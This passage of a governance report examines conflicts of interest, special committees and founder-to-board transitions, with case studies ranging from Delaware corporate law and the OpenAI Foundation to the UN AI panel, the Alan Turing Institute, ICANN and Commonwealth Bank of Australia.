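Recusal works well when a conflict is rare. Christiano, for example, is still a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Others at the center can do that work, though it loses his help with the subject he knows best.

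If three of the Lund Institute's seven directors left the room, the other four could still decide. If OpenAI's nine dual directors recused themselves from a deal between the foundation and the company, only two directors would remain. Delaware's default rule requires a majority of directors, here six, to attend before a board can act. The nine could stay to meet that requirement and abstain, but the other two would then have to debate the deal in front of the colleagues whose position they were judging.

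Courts have faced a more extreme version of this problem. In 1980 the US Supreme Court decided a case about federal judges' pay even though every justice had a stake in it, because any other federal judge would have had one too. A board rarely has that justification, because it can appoint new directors without the conflict or delegate the decision to existing directors who don't have it.

For OpenAI's foundation, that would mean a committee of Kolter and Christiano. They specialize in AI, not in valuing companies, so they would need their own bankers and lawyers. They would also need some protection from the other nine directors. In a nonprofit without members, the board usually elects its own directors, so the nine could decline to re-elect Kolter and Christiano if they disliked the committee's answer.

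### What makes a special committee able to refuse

Delaware's courts have spent decades deciding when to take such a committee seriously. The usual case involves a company that does business with its controlling shareholder. The controller is on both sides of the deal, and the directors may owe it their seats. If other shareholders sue, a judge may apply a demanding test called entire fairness, under which the defendants must normally prove that both the process and the price were fair.

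In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court explained how a company could avoid that test. Before any bargaining over the price, the controller had to promise not to proceed without the consent of both a special committee and a majority of the other shareholders. The committee had to be independent of the controller, choose its own advisers, take proper care over the price, and have the power to "say no definitively".

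The case of Southern Peru, a mining company, shows why the power to refuse matters. In 2004 its controlling shareholder, Grupo México, offered to sell it another mining business for about $3 billion in shares. Southern Peru's board set up a committee of capable directors but told it only to "evaluate" the offer. The committee's bankers first valued the business far below the price. The committee then looked for ways to make the price seem reasonable instead of walking away. Leo Strine, the judge, concluded in 2011 that the committee had fallen into a "controlled mindset", and awarded Southern Peru about $2 billion, including interest.

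A reviewer can learn a lot from the wording of the document that sets up a committee. Members who are told to consider, evaluate or advise may never think of refusing.

### Tornetta v. Musk

Personal loyalty was central to the best-known recent case. In January 2018 Tesla's board approved a pay plan for Elon Musk, its chief executive, that could give him share options worth up to $55.8 billion if the company met a series of targets. Most of the other shareholders who voted supported it, but Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued.

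In January 2024, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of Delaware's Court of Chancery ordered the plan cancelled. Although Musk held only about 22% of the shares, she found that he had controlled Tesla in this deal, partly through his ties to the people who were supposed to bargain with him. One director on the compensation committee, Antonio Gracias, had done business with Musk for many years, and their families had gone on holiday together. Tesla's general counsel, who acted as a go-between, had been Musk's divorce lawyer.

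As those ties might suggest, the committee let Musk propose the size of the award and largely set the timetable. The directors didn't seriously ask whether a man who already owned more than a fifth of Tesla needed another $55.8 billion to stay. The shareholder vote did not save the plan, because Tesla had told shareholders that the directors were independent and had left out important facts about the negotiations.

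In June 2024, Tesla disclosed the court's findings to its shareholders and asked them to approve the plan again, which they did. McCormick ruled that December that a vote after the trial could not change the result. But in December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the plan, because Tesla had hit the targets and cancelling the award would have left Musk unpaid for six years of work. The justices awarded one dollar in damages and did not settle whether the directors had breached their duties, a question on which they disagreed.

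Critics of the first ruling can fairly say that Tesla's shareholders did extremely well under the plan and twice voted for it. That is a reason to doubt that they suffered a loss, but it doesn't make the committee independent. The case took more than seven years to produce an award of one dollar, which is a good argument for examining committee members' friendships before the committee starts work.

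### The 2025 statute

By then Delaware had changed its rules. McCormick's ruling angered Musk, who moved Tesla's legal home to Texas, and other companies left or threatened to. In March 2025 the state enacted Senate Bill 21, which makes deals with controlling shareholders easier to defend:

- A shareholder who lacks a majority of the votes, and cannot choose a majority of the board, counts as controlling only with at least a third of the votes and real power over management. Musk's 22% would have been too little.
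- Most deals now need the approval of either a committee or the other shareholders. Only a deal that takes a company private needs both.
- The committee must have at least two members whom the board considers disinterested, and the board must expressly give it the power to negotiate and to reject the deal.
- If a listed company's board has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, a court will presume that the director is disinterested. A shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to prove otherwise.

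Supporters of the statute wanted more predictable law, and the old rules did leave companies unsure who counted as a controller. The statute also keeps the lesson of Southern Peru. But its presumption gives great weight to what boards say about their own members, a weakness it shares with paragraph 15 of OpenAI's agreement. This weakness matters most for conflicts based on friendship, because outsiders can seldom get detailed evidence of a friendship before a trial.

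The OpenAI Foundation is a controlling shareholder under the new definition because it appoints the company's whole board. Anthropic's founders, with 50.1% of the general vote, probably count as well. However, these rules protect a company's other shareholders from the controller, whereas OpenAI's critics worry that the foundation will be too generous to the company. Only an attorney general could insist that the foundation set up a proper committee. The foundation could do so voluntarily before it next negotiates with the company, using Delaware's conditions as a checklist.

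### CareFirst

CareFirst was the nonprofit Blue Cross health insurer for Maryland, Delaware and Washington, DC. In 2001 it announced a plan to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for about $1.3 billion. In 2003 a public official examined how CareFirst's board had handled conflicts of interest and rejected the plan outright. WellPoint had grown out of Blue Cross of California, whose own conversion OpenAI's opponents later cited as a precedent.

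Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, had to decide whether the deal was in the public interest. He hired his own advisers, held public hearings and questioned directors and executives under oath. In March 2003 he refused permission and published a long report explaining why.

Larsen found that the directors had treated CareFirst as an ordinary business and given little thought to its nonprofit mission. They had not properly tested the executives' argument that the company needed to convert before accepting it, and they had not obtained a fair price. The executives who negotiated the sale, led by the chief executive, William Jews, stood to receive tens of millions of dollars in bonuses and other payments if it went through. The board had approved these payments.

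The executives had a financial interest in the sale, and disclosing it to the board did not remove the conflict. The directors' fault was closer to personal loyalty, because they trusted managers they should have questioned. A separate committee with its own bankers might have asked why the people recommending the sale would become rich from it.

The state legislature backed Larsen by passing a law that restated CareFirst's nonprofit mission, limited executives' pay and replaced most of the Maryland directors. The national Blue Cross association objected to the degree of state control and moved to take away the company's right to use the brand. A settlement in June 2003 let CareFirst keep the brand and preserved many of the reforms. William Jews, the chief executive, stayed until 2006. He was due about $18 million in severance when he left, but in 2008 a later commissioner let CareFirst pay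 only about half of it.

CareFirst is still a nonprofit and one of the largest insurers in its region, which casts doubt on the claim that it had to convert. But an established regional insurer needs far less capital than an AI company, so its survival is weak evidence of whether OpenAI could have raised money under its old structure. It is more useful to compare how the two reviews were conducted. Larsen took evidence in public and published his findings on the board's conduct. The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI did neither, so the public never learned how OpenAI's directors managed their own conflicts during the negotiations.

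### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The United Nations panel on AI has 40 members who assess research on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. They come from universities, companies and civil society, so some have ties to the industry they assess. Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a research scientist at Microsoft, are both members, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

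The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), relies mainly on disclosure. Candidates must declare every financial, professional and personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. The resolution also bars UN employees from membership, allows at most two members with the same nationality or affiliation, and says donations should be public. It has no rule on recusal and doesn't say who should read the declarations or whether the public may see them.

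The panel published its first report in July 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that it contained no declarations of members' interests. It named the donors, which were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each gave or on what conditions. They stressed that this was no evidence of improper influence. They wanted published declarations and a standing committee that could order recusals. (Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the outlet that ran the article has received Omidyar money. The article disclosed both facts.)

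The dispute sharpened that September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts, but that would not by itself show that anyone broke the rules, since the resolution assumes that members will have conflicts and requires them to disclose them. A breach would mean a member had failed to declare something, which the public can't check without seeing the declarations. Indirect ties are also hard to classify. If a foundation that once invested in an AI company funds a member's laboratory, the member may honestly think there is nothing to declare.

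The UN says that disclosure and members' service in a personal capacity help to keep the panel impartial. The United Nations' *FAQ* adds that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". This partly answers Tucker and colleagues, who had asked whether governments could filter the panel's reports, but it doesn't address the members' own interests. Google still pays Barral, for example, even though she serves in a personal capacity and does not speak for the company.

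Other scientific bodies do more to control conflicts of interest. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps them confidential but has a committee review them. The IPCC's member governments decide its conflict policy together. The resolution on the AI panel set up no such process because governments could not agree on detailed principles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

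Recusal would be far easier at the UN than at OpenAI. If Barral and Tadesse stayed out of any passage about their employers' products, the other 38 members could still write it. Recusal would stop working if most members had industry funding, and only someone who had read all 40 declarations could tell whether they did.

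## Testing the transition from founder to lasting board

Conflict rules can keep a founder's friend out of a vote, but the founder may still decide who sits on the board next year. A transition plan is meant to end that power along with the founder's others, and a reviewer can test it with five questions:

1. Which powers pass?
2. Who receives them?
3. On what date, or after what event?
4. Who certifies that each step has happened?
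5. What happens if somebody misses a step?

Suppose Maria Lund agrees in 2027 to give up her remaining control of the Lund Institute. She is still its only member, her family foundation still pays four-fifths of the budget, and the chief executive still sends her the board papers before the directors see them. Her plan might look like this:

| Power | Who receives it | Date or event | Who certifies | If the step is missed |
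|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing directors | A panel that three universities choose | January 1, 2028 | The institute's auditor | Lund's membership ends anyway |
| Amending the rules | Two-thirds of the directors, with the panel's consent | January 1, 2028 | The auditor | Lund's consent stops counting |
| Funding | The board, through a fixed grant that shrinks over four years | Every January | The auditor | The unpaid sum becomes a debt the institute can sue for |
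| Early sight of board papers | Nobody | 30 days after signing | The chair | The chief executive must explain it to the full board |

The last column matters most. Lund's membership ends on January 1, 2028, without her having to sign anything. If the plan required her to resign, she could delay by finding fault with the new panel, and directors she could still dismiss would have to sue her. Money is harder to handle because someone has to pay a grant, so the plan turns her promise of funding into a debt.

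The second column is easy to neglect. If Lund's membership ended and nobody took over her power to remove directors, the seven directors would choose their own successors and answer to no one, much as Ben & Jerry's directors did.

A plan can tie the founder's handover to a date or an event. A date is hard to manipulate, but it may arrive when the institution is in trouble. An event such as "when the institute is financially stable" suits the circumstances better, but someone has to decide whether it has happened, and the founder will usually want to be that person. A plan can also name both and use whichever comes first. Anthropic phased in its trust's seats this way, by time or money raised, but its founders' share lapses only when enough founders have left.

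### How long a founder's majority lasts

Many plans replace a board gradually, so that it does not lose all its experience at once. Suppose a founder chose all nine directors of an institution, and three seats come up each year. Let *r* be the number of the three sitting directors who are reappointed. After *t* years, for the first three years, the number of the founder's choices still on the board is

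*F* = 9 − *t*(3 − *r*)

A majority of the nine seats is five. If none of the three members whose terms end each year is reappointed, six of the founder's choices remain after one year and three after two, which is too few for a majority. If two of the three are reappointed each year, six remain after three years. The founder can then truthfully say that every seat has come up for appointment, although the founder's choices still outnumber the newcomers two to one.

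Without term limits, that majority could last indefinitely. The next table adds a two-term limit, which counts a director's first term even if it was short.

| Reappointed each year | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of three | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two of three | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
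| All three | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Even if the board reappoints everyone it can, the members chosen by the founder lose their majority after five years. The limit on reappointment contributes more to this change than the yearly schedule does, because it applies even when members are unwilling to replace a colleague.

These counts understate the founder's influence if the board fills its own seats. In the first year, the founder's appointees select all the new directors, and they may look for people like themselves. A reviewer could apply a stricter test, counting a director as independent of the founder only if most of the people who appointed that director were also independent. Under this test a self-appointing board never becomes independent, which is too harsh, because loyalty to a founder fades as the people who knew the founder leave. But the test suggests that a reviewer should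 look at who makes the appointments before looking at the timetable.

### The founders' vetoes at the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute's founders gave up power because a funder made them. The founders were the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, University College London, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body. Their 2015 joint venture agreement still governed the institute in 2023, when EPSRC asked a panel to examine the institute's first years and advise on whether to keep funding it.

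EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) found that the agreement drew the trustees into operational decisions and gave each of them a veto, which had sometimes made decisions slow and difficult. The panel also saw a risk that the board over-represented the founding universities, and found that hard to justify because they no longer provided core funding, which pays for rent, managers and other running costs. Some researchers elsewhere felt shut out and saw the institute as a competitor for grants, though the government had named it the national institute for their field.

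Auditors from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), EPSRC's parent body, reviewed the institute's governance at the same time and were less critical. They rated it "moderate" and described a good system with some room for improvement. They concentrated on how the board managed risk, reported and supervised spending, while the panel asked whether the board was the right one for a national institute. An institution can do well on the first question and badly on the second. The auditors agreed with the panel that the founders would have to renegotiate the constitution.

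The panel was independent of the five founding universities, since none of its members came from them, but it was less independent of the state. EPSRC, the sixth founder, had appointed the panel and supplied its secretariat, and had an official on the institute's board until August 2023. Three of the panel's seven full members worked for the government, two of them at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which paid for one of the institute's research centers. So one founder had arranged a review of the power of the other five. The panel's findings on the vetoes were probably right, but nobody had asked it to consider whether EPSRC might end up with too much influence.

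### New rules in return for public money

The panel recommended at least £15 million a year for another five years, on four conditions. The governance condition required a revised constitution that the trustees and EPSRC both accepted, with a written plan of the specific changes. It had to be in place by the end of 2024, and preferably before EPSRC awarded any more core funding.

This answers most of the five questions for a transition plan. The panel named the power to be transferred (the universities' control), a deadline, a body to certify the change, and a penalty for missing the deadline. It was vaguest about who should receive the power. It wanted a board that represented the wider field and acted "in the interest of the whole of the UK", but those criteria don't specify whom to appoint.

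The founders changed the constitution in February 2024, ten months early. That spring EPSRC awarded £100 million over five years, starting at £18 million and rising by £1 million a year. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) describes the new rules:

- Each founder may have one trustee, but it can only offer a shortlist, and the board decides.
- The board recruits independent trustees openly, and they must at least equal the founders' nominees in number.
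- An independent trustee chairs the board and has the casting vote if it is deadlocked. Appointing the chair takes a supermajority, while removing the chair takes a simple majority.
- The founders keep some reserved matters.

The founders' nominees kept their majority at first. At the end of March 2024 the board had five trustees from the founding universities and four independents. According to The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), Edinburgh and Oxford replaced their trustees that November, which left the balance unchanged. The numbers became equal when Frank Kelly of Cambridge retired in April 2025, and the independents gained a majority when Sally Radwan joined in June. If Cambridge fills its seat, the two sides will be level again and the chair's casting vote will decide tied votes.

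The founders also remain the institute's legal members. If their reserved matters include the usual ones in British company law, and each of the six has one vote, four of them could remove a trustee and five could rewrite the articles. The universities could then outvote EPSRC and take back their old powers, but they would be breaking an agreement with the body that funds the institute. The public grant therefore deters the universities from undoing the new constitution, though there is no comparable safeguard against whoever controls the grant.

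The reform also removed a source of outside advice, because the founders' rewritten agreement no longer provided for a committee that advised the chief executive on research. The board had already suspended a separate group of international scientific advisers in 2021–22, intending to revive it once the new strategy was ready. Neither had returned by the end of March 2024. A transition plan should list the checks that will disappear along with the founder's powers and what will replace them.

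### The minister's letter

The institute used its new grant to concentrate on fewer subjects. It reviewed more than 100 research projects and closed, completed or spun out 78 of them. Many employees objected, and 93 of them signed a letter at the end of 2024 expressing no confidence in the leadership, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*.

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the minister for science and technology, wrote to the chair, Doug Gurr. The institute's strategy then had three priorities: health, the environment, and defense and security. Kyle wanted it to put defense, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first. He acknowledged that the institute was independent, but argued that its "current reliance on public funding" made value for public money essential. Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* reports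 that he also asked for executives with a relevant background. He said the institute should keep the money it needed for its reforms, but that the government might review its longer-term funding the following year.

The letter had no legal force. A minister could not appoint a trustee, veto a decision or give the charity a binding order, as ministers once could with Scottish Natural Heritage. But in 2024–25 the institute received £22.7 million from public research councils and £14.4 million through a subsidiary that handles its defense and security partnership, together about three-quarters of its £49 million income. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that the institute agreed on August 15 to "step up" its defense work. Employees had alleged that Kyle threatened to withdraw the funding if it did not.

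By then staff had complained to the Charity Commission about the institute's governance and internal culture. They had already complained anonymously to its funder, UKRI, which passed the complaint to the institute's own whistleblowing team. UKRI explained that it did not investigate directly because the institute was an independent legal entity. Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reports this explanation and the institute's statement that an independent investigation had found no concerns.

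UKRI's position was legally sound, but it was awkward for the government to treat the institute as independent when its staff complained and, in the same summer, as dependent when seeking a different research program. If a funder can shape an institution's strategy but has no duty to hear complaints about the results, people inside the institution have no obvious place to take those complaints.

Jean Innes, the chief executive, resigned at the end of August, and the Commission opened a compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). Innes said her work on the new strategy was concluding and it was the right time for new leadership. A new minister soon replaced Kyle, but the policy continued. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords on September 18 that the government was working with UKRI and the institute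 to deliver Kyle's vision. Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reproduces his answer.

In March 2026 the Charity Commission gave the institute advice. This was a mild response, since the Commission can also issue official warnings, open a statutory inquiry and, after an inquiry, remove trustees. Its role was to assess whether the trustees were meeting their legal duties. Trustees may agree with a minister if they have decided for themselves that doing so serves the charity's purpose, which for the institute is education through research in data science.

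### The reviews of 2026

EPSRC had attached a review at the halfway point to its five-year grant, and UKRI published the results in April 2026. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports that the reviewers found clear evidence of scientific excellence but judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". They made five main recommendations:

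- a single mission with national resilience, security and defense at its core
- stronger and more transparent governance and priority-setting
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer engagement with important stakeholders, including seats for them on the board
- a framework for measuring value for money, agreed with EPSRC

The third recommendation fills the gap left by the earlier changes. The auditors had warned in 2023 that the institute needed a way to get external strategic advice, so the gap was visible before the founders signed the new constitution.

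The fourth recommendation could work against the 2024 reform. If the new stakeholders on the board are universities outside the original five, the recommendation completes what the 2023 panel wanted. If they are government departments that buy the institute's research, one group of interested parties will have replaced another. The panel said in 2023 that a national institute should be independent and "unbeholden to either corporate or other vested interests".

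The Alan Turing Institute's leadership was changing at the same time. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’* reported that Gurr was leaving to chair the competition regulator and that a new chief executive, George Williamson, was due to start in May. The institute advertised that spring for at least two new trustees, and in July for a chair who understood the importance of AI to defense and would hold or obtain security clearance. The board, not the government, was making these appointments, but the clearance requirement gives officials some influence over who can serve, because the state decides who gets clearance.

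UKRI asked the institute for a plan by September 2026 and promised an independent assessment of it. On November 30, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress" and concluded that the institute was on the right trajectory. Progress on value for money benefits the institute's funders, but it does not show that the board could refuse them.

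### Did influence pass from the founders to the funder?

Much of the control passed to the funder, EPSRC, though it did not take the universities' votes. EPSRC's adviser on the board, Kedar Pandya, is not a trustee, but he also advised the 2023 panel and signed off its report for EPSRC. Judged by seats and votes alone, the board became more independent between 2023 and 2025, but in those years the institute changed its constitution to satisfy a funder, then changed its priorities after a minister's letter.

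The old vetoes might have slowed the second change, the move towards defense. Under the 2015 agreement, a single trustee who thought health research mattered more could have held it up, or at least demanded a public argument. The same trustee could also have blocked good decisions, which was why the panel wanted to remove the vetoes. Nobody can know whether any university would have used its veto against the government, since all of them depend on public research money too.

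The reform may not have caused the shift. The institute relied on public money before 2024, and security was already one of its three priorities. A government may also reasonably decide what it wants from a national institute, and it answers to voters, while the five universities answered to nobody for how they controlled the institute. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, made a different criticism in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. He objected to using the focus on defense as cover for a wider failure of the institution, though he did not think the focus itself "inherently problematic".

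The panel saw part of the danger. It asked for funding of at least five years at a time, because single-year grants had kept the institute from planning. It also wanted a clear definition of the institute's role with respect to government. EPSRC provided the five-year funding. But a five-year grant with a mid-term review gives real security for about two years, especially if the reviewers can recommend a new mission.

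A reviewer who had checked who now held each power might have asked for three more protections. EPSRC could have fixed the criteria for the midterm review when it made the grant, so that the institute would be judged on the strategy EPSRC had agreed to fund. The institute could have promised to publish any request from a minister to change its research, along with the trustees' reasons for accepting or refusing. And EPSRC could have guaranteed two years' notice of any cut, so that trustees who refused a request would have time to look for other money. The government could still have changed its mind, but the trustees would have had a realistic chance to disagree.

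### The US government leaves the internet's naming system

The United States faced a similar problem when it gave up its role in managing the internet's addresses, and it took far longer to decide who should receive its power.

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numbers that computers use to find one another. Its master list, the root zone, records who runs each ending, such as .org or .uk. In 1998, at the US government's prompting, a nonprofit called the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) formed in California to coordinate the system. The government appointed none of ICANN's directors, but it held the contract under which ICANN managed the root zone and had the right to approve each change to the list. It could also give the contract to someone else. In 2012 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency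 in charge, rejected ICANN's bid to renew the contract and made it apply again.

The government had meant to end its oversight much earlier, and promised in a 1998 policy paper to do so by September 30, 2000. The date passed and nothing happened, because the paper attached no consequence to missing it and nobody outside the government could enforce the deadline.

In March 2014 NTIA tried again, this time with published criteria. It asked ICANN to bring together companies, engineers, governments and users to write a proposal, which had to:

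- support and enhance the existing model, in which all these groups take part in decisions
- keep the naming system secure, stable and resilient
- meet the needs of the people and organizations that use the service
- keep the internet open

NTIA also said it would not accept any plan that replaced it with a government or an intergovernmental body. With this condition, it ruled out the most likely unwelcome successor to its power two years before the handover. The 2023 panel at the Turing Institute set no comparable limit on who could gain from the universities leaving.

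One group of 30 people combined the proposals for running the technical functions. A second group worked on how to hold ICANN's board accountable once the government could no longer threaten to move the contract. It separated changes that had to be in place, or firmly promised, before the handover from changes that could wait. Its law firms were separate from ICANN's, though ICANN paid them.

### Outside checks and the new powers over ICANN's board

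The lawyers mattered because the group and ICANN's board disagreed about power. The group first wanted ICANN to have a single legal member, through which the different communities would act together. Members of a California nonprofit have strong legal rights, including some that no bylaw can remove. The board objected that this arrangement would be untested and might destabilize the organization. They compromised on a "designator", which can appoint and remove directors and enforce that right in court, but has few other powers unless the bylaws grant them.

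The result was the Empowered Community, which consists of five groups representing address registries, country-code operators, other domain name interests, ordinary users, and governments. Acting together, they can remove directors, recall the whole board apart from the chief executive, reject budgets, and block changes to the bylaws. Certain fundamental bylaws can't change without their approval. They can also take the board to an independent panel whose rulings the board must follow.

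Recalling ICANN's board requires the support of four of the five groups. The governments' group normally acts by consensus and would rarely be able to support a recall, so a recall would usually need all four of the others. This threshold protects ICANN from a hasty recall, but it may be so high that the board has little reason to fear removal. The bylaws also require the community to name an interim board when it recalls the old one. OpenAI's directors had no comparable plan in 2023 for what would follow if the staff rejected their decision.

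The proposal was not ready when the contract expired in September 2015, so NTIA extended the contract for a year. Missing the deadline therefore left power with the founder. That was a sensible default for a system the whole internet relied on, but it would be a poor one if the founder wanted to stay in power.

NTIA certified the result itself, which would normally be a weakness because founders judge their own departure poorly, but several other bodies were watching. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised NTIA in 2015 to judge the proposal against a recognized framework, and NTIA did so. Congress barred the agency from spending money on giving up its role until the end of September 2016. It also held hearings at which opponents, led by Senator Ted Cruz, argued that authoritarian governments would gain control of the internet. NTIA announced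 in June 2016 that the proposal met its criteria. Four states sued to stop the handover, and a federal judge in Texas refused their request on September 30, hours before the contract ran out.

### ICANN after the handover

The technical service continued without interruption, and no government or intergovernmental body took over the root zone. ICANN now contracts the work to an affiliate, whose customers monitor its performance. A review every few years can recommend moving the work to another operator, which partly replaces the government's old threat to do so.

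The powers over the board are harder to judge. In its first eight years, the Empowered Community approved several changes to the fundamental bylaws but never recalled the board. The directors may have behaved well because they knew the Community could recall them, or the threshold may be too high for anyone to try.

The biggest public test after the handover began in November 2019, when the nonprofit that controls .org, a domain ending many charities use, agreed to sell the registry to a private equity firm for $1.135 billion. The sale needed the ICANN board's consent. Charities protested, but the Empowered Community's new powers did not let it reject a decision of this kind. In April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises ICANN because it is a California charity, urged the board to refuse, and two weeks later it did. His letter was not the only pressure on the board, but his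 authority predated the handover and did not depend on it. If a founder leaves a charity in place, its regulator keeps authority over it, as OpenAI's leaders later found.

The independent panels have had some effect. Namecheap, which sells domain names, challenged ICANN's 2019 decision to lift the limits on .org prices. In December 2022 a panel ruled that ICANN had broken its own rules in how it made the decision. The case took almost three years, and the limits stayed lifted throughout.

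The 2016 bylaws also called for a standing panel of at least seven trained people to hear such disputes, but more than five years after the handover ICANN still had not set one up. The US government had given up its leverage by then, and the bylaws imposed no penalty for the delay. In the meantime, ICANN and the challenger in a dispute each picked one panelist, and those two chose the third.

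## What reviews have achieved in other sectors

As ICANN's missing panel shows, an institution can adopt a rule without acting on it. People often confuse three possible results of a review: an adopted recommendation, a change in conduct, and a better outcome. Suppose reviewers tell a hospital's directors to study patients' complaints every month. The directors adopt the recommendation when they pass a rule requiring this. Their conduct changes if they read the complaints and act on them. The outcome improves only if fewer patients come to harm.

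Adoption is the easiest of the three to count, so institutions and reviewers tend to report it. Five reviews outside AI have enough of a public record to examine the other two.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In August 2017 AUSTRAC, the Australian agency that polices money laundering, sued Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest financial institution. The bank already had a record of charging customers for financial advice they never received, selling them unsuitable loans and insurance, and using an outdated definition of a heart attack in its insurance policies. Later that month the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, announced an inquiry into the bank's governance, culture and accountability.

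APRA chose the three panel members, and its staff did much of the fieldwork with the consultancy Oliver Wyman. The panel was therefore independent of the bank but not of the regulator. One member, John Laker, had chaired APRA until 2014, so the panel was badly placed to ask whether APRA had been too lenient.

For the *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018), a panel interviewed directors and staff, read board papers and minutes, and surveyed employees over six months. It concluded that financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution". The bank paid close attention to financial risks, but nobody was clearly responsible for the risk that it would break the law or mistreat its customers. Its system for managing such risks "worked better on paper than in practice", and senior managers rarely lost much pay when things went wrong.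 The bank had known about many of these faults for years. It had started to clarify who was responsible for which risks in 2010 and was still doing so in 2018. The panel thought this work gained momentum only in 2017, under outside pressure.

The panel made 35 recommendations, and APRA had two ways to enforce them. The bank gave it a binding promise under the Banking Act, which APRA's *Enforceable Undertaking* (2018) records. APRA also raised the bank's minimum capital requirement by A$1 billion, and APRA (2018) said the charge would stay until the bank had dealt with the recommendations to its satisfaction. (Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. A bank that must hold more of it has less room to lend or pay dividends.)

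The bank had 60 days to agree a repair plan with APRA that made a particular executive accountable for each action. It also had to appoint an independent reviewer, approved by APRA, to report to APRA every three months (Commonwealth Bank, 2018). It appointed Promontory, a consultancy owned by IBM.

APRA halved the charge in November 2020. APRA (2020) said that its own checks supported Promontory's account of the progress, but that a lot of work remained. Promontory finished in September 2021, and APRA spent another year checking before it removed the other half on September 30, 2022. Commonwealth Bank (2022) calculated that this added 0.15 percentage points to its main capital ratio. The charge was modest for such a large bank, but it was public, and the bank could not end it by announcing that it had changed.

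The bank adopted every recommendation, and there is good evidence that it also changed its conduct. Promontory's *Independent Review of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's Remedial Action Plan* (2021) describes directors who now receive regular analyses of customers' complaints, and executives whose pay depends partly on how they manage risk. Its reviewers watched staff ask whether the bank should do something, as well as whether it legally could, and saw the answers change decisions. But they wrote that some results had "just passed", and gave the bank a list of less urgent work.

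The bank chose its own reviewer, Promontory, just as the polluting factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. This might have made Promontory lenient, but APRA reduced the risk by approving the choice and doing its own checks, much as the repeat visits did in the Gujarat experiment.

The effect on customers is harder to judge. Promontory said that proving the changes would last was the "long game", and nobody has published a count of harmed customers that separates the inquiry's effect from other causes. The bank also had a new chief executive from April 2018, paid A$700 million to settle the money laundering case, and faced a royal commission that questioned bankers in public for much of that year. Any of these could have improved its behavior.

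APRA then asked 36 other large financial institutions to assess themselves. National Australia Bank reported weaknesses, and APRA imposed a capital add-on of A$500 million on it in July 2019, according to FX News Group's *Australian regulator removes NAB's operational risk capital add-on*. The add-on may have been justified, but it gave other institutions a reason to be less frank. Westpac, another large bank, also assessed itself, but APRA had to investigate it in 2020 and put it under a similar regime.

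### The approval of Mid Staffordshire

Mid Staffordshire ran the main hospital in the English town of Stafford. In 2007 it applied to become a foundation trust, a public hospital body with more freedom from central government. The regulator, Monitor, had to decide whether Mid Staffordshire was well governed, financially sound and legally in order, and it could refuse the application, as a licensing body can. Monitor approved it on February 1, 2008, while many of the hospital's patients were receiving appalling care.

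Robert Francis, a senior lawyer, later examined the decision in a public inquiry that the health secretary had ordered. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) found that the approval "was wrong" and that Monitor could have seen this at the time.

Monitor's assessors visited the hospital in October and November 2007 and learned that fewer than half the staff would have wanted to be treated there. They also learned that the hospital had cut about 103 full-time nursing, midwifery and health visiting posts in two years, that its financial plan relied on further cuts, and that it had 27% more deaths in 2005–06 than expected for its mix of patients.

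The managers blamed the death rate on poor record-keeping. An internal check did find that 80% of a sample of diagnoses needed recoding, but nobody had properly examined whether the care was poor too. The managers also pointed out that 1.94% of all their patients died, slightly below the national figure of 2.02%. But among patients with the conditions the index covers, the hospital's rate was 6.31%, compared with 4.78% nationally.

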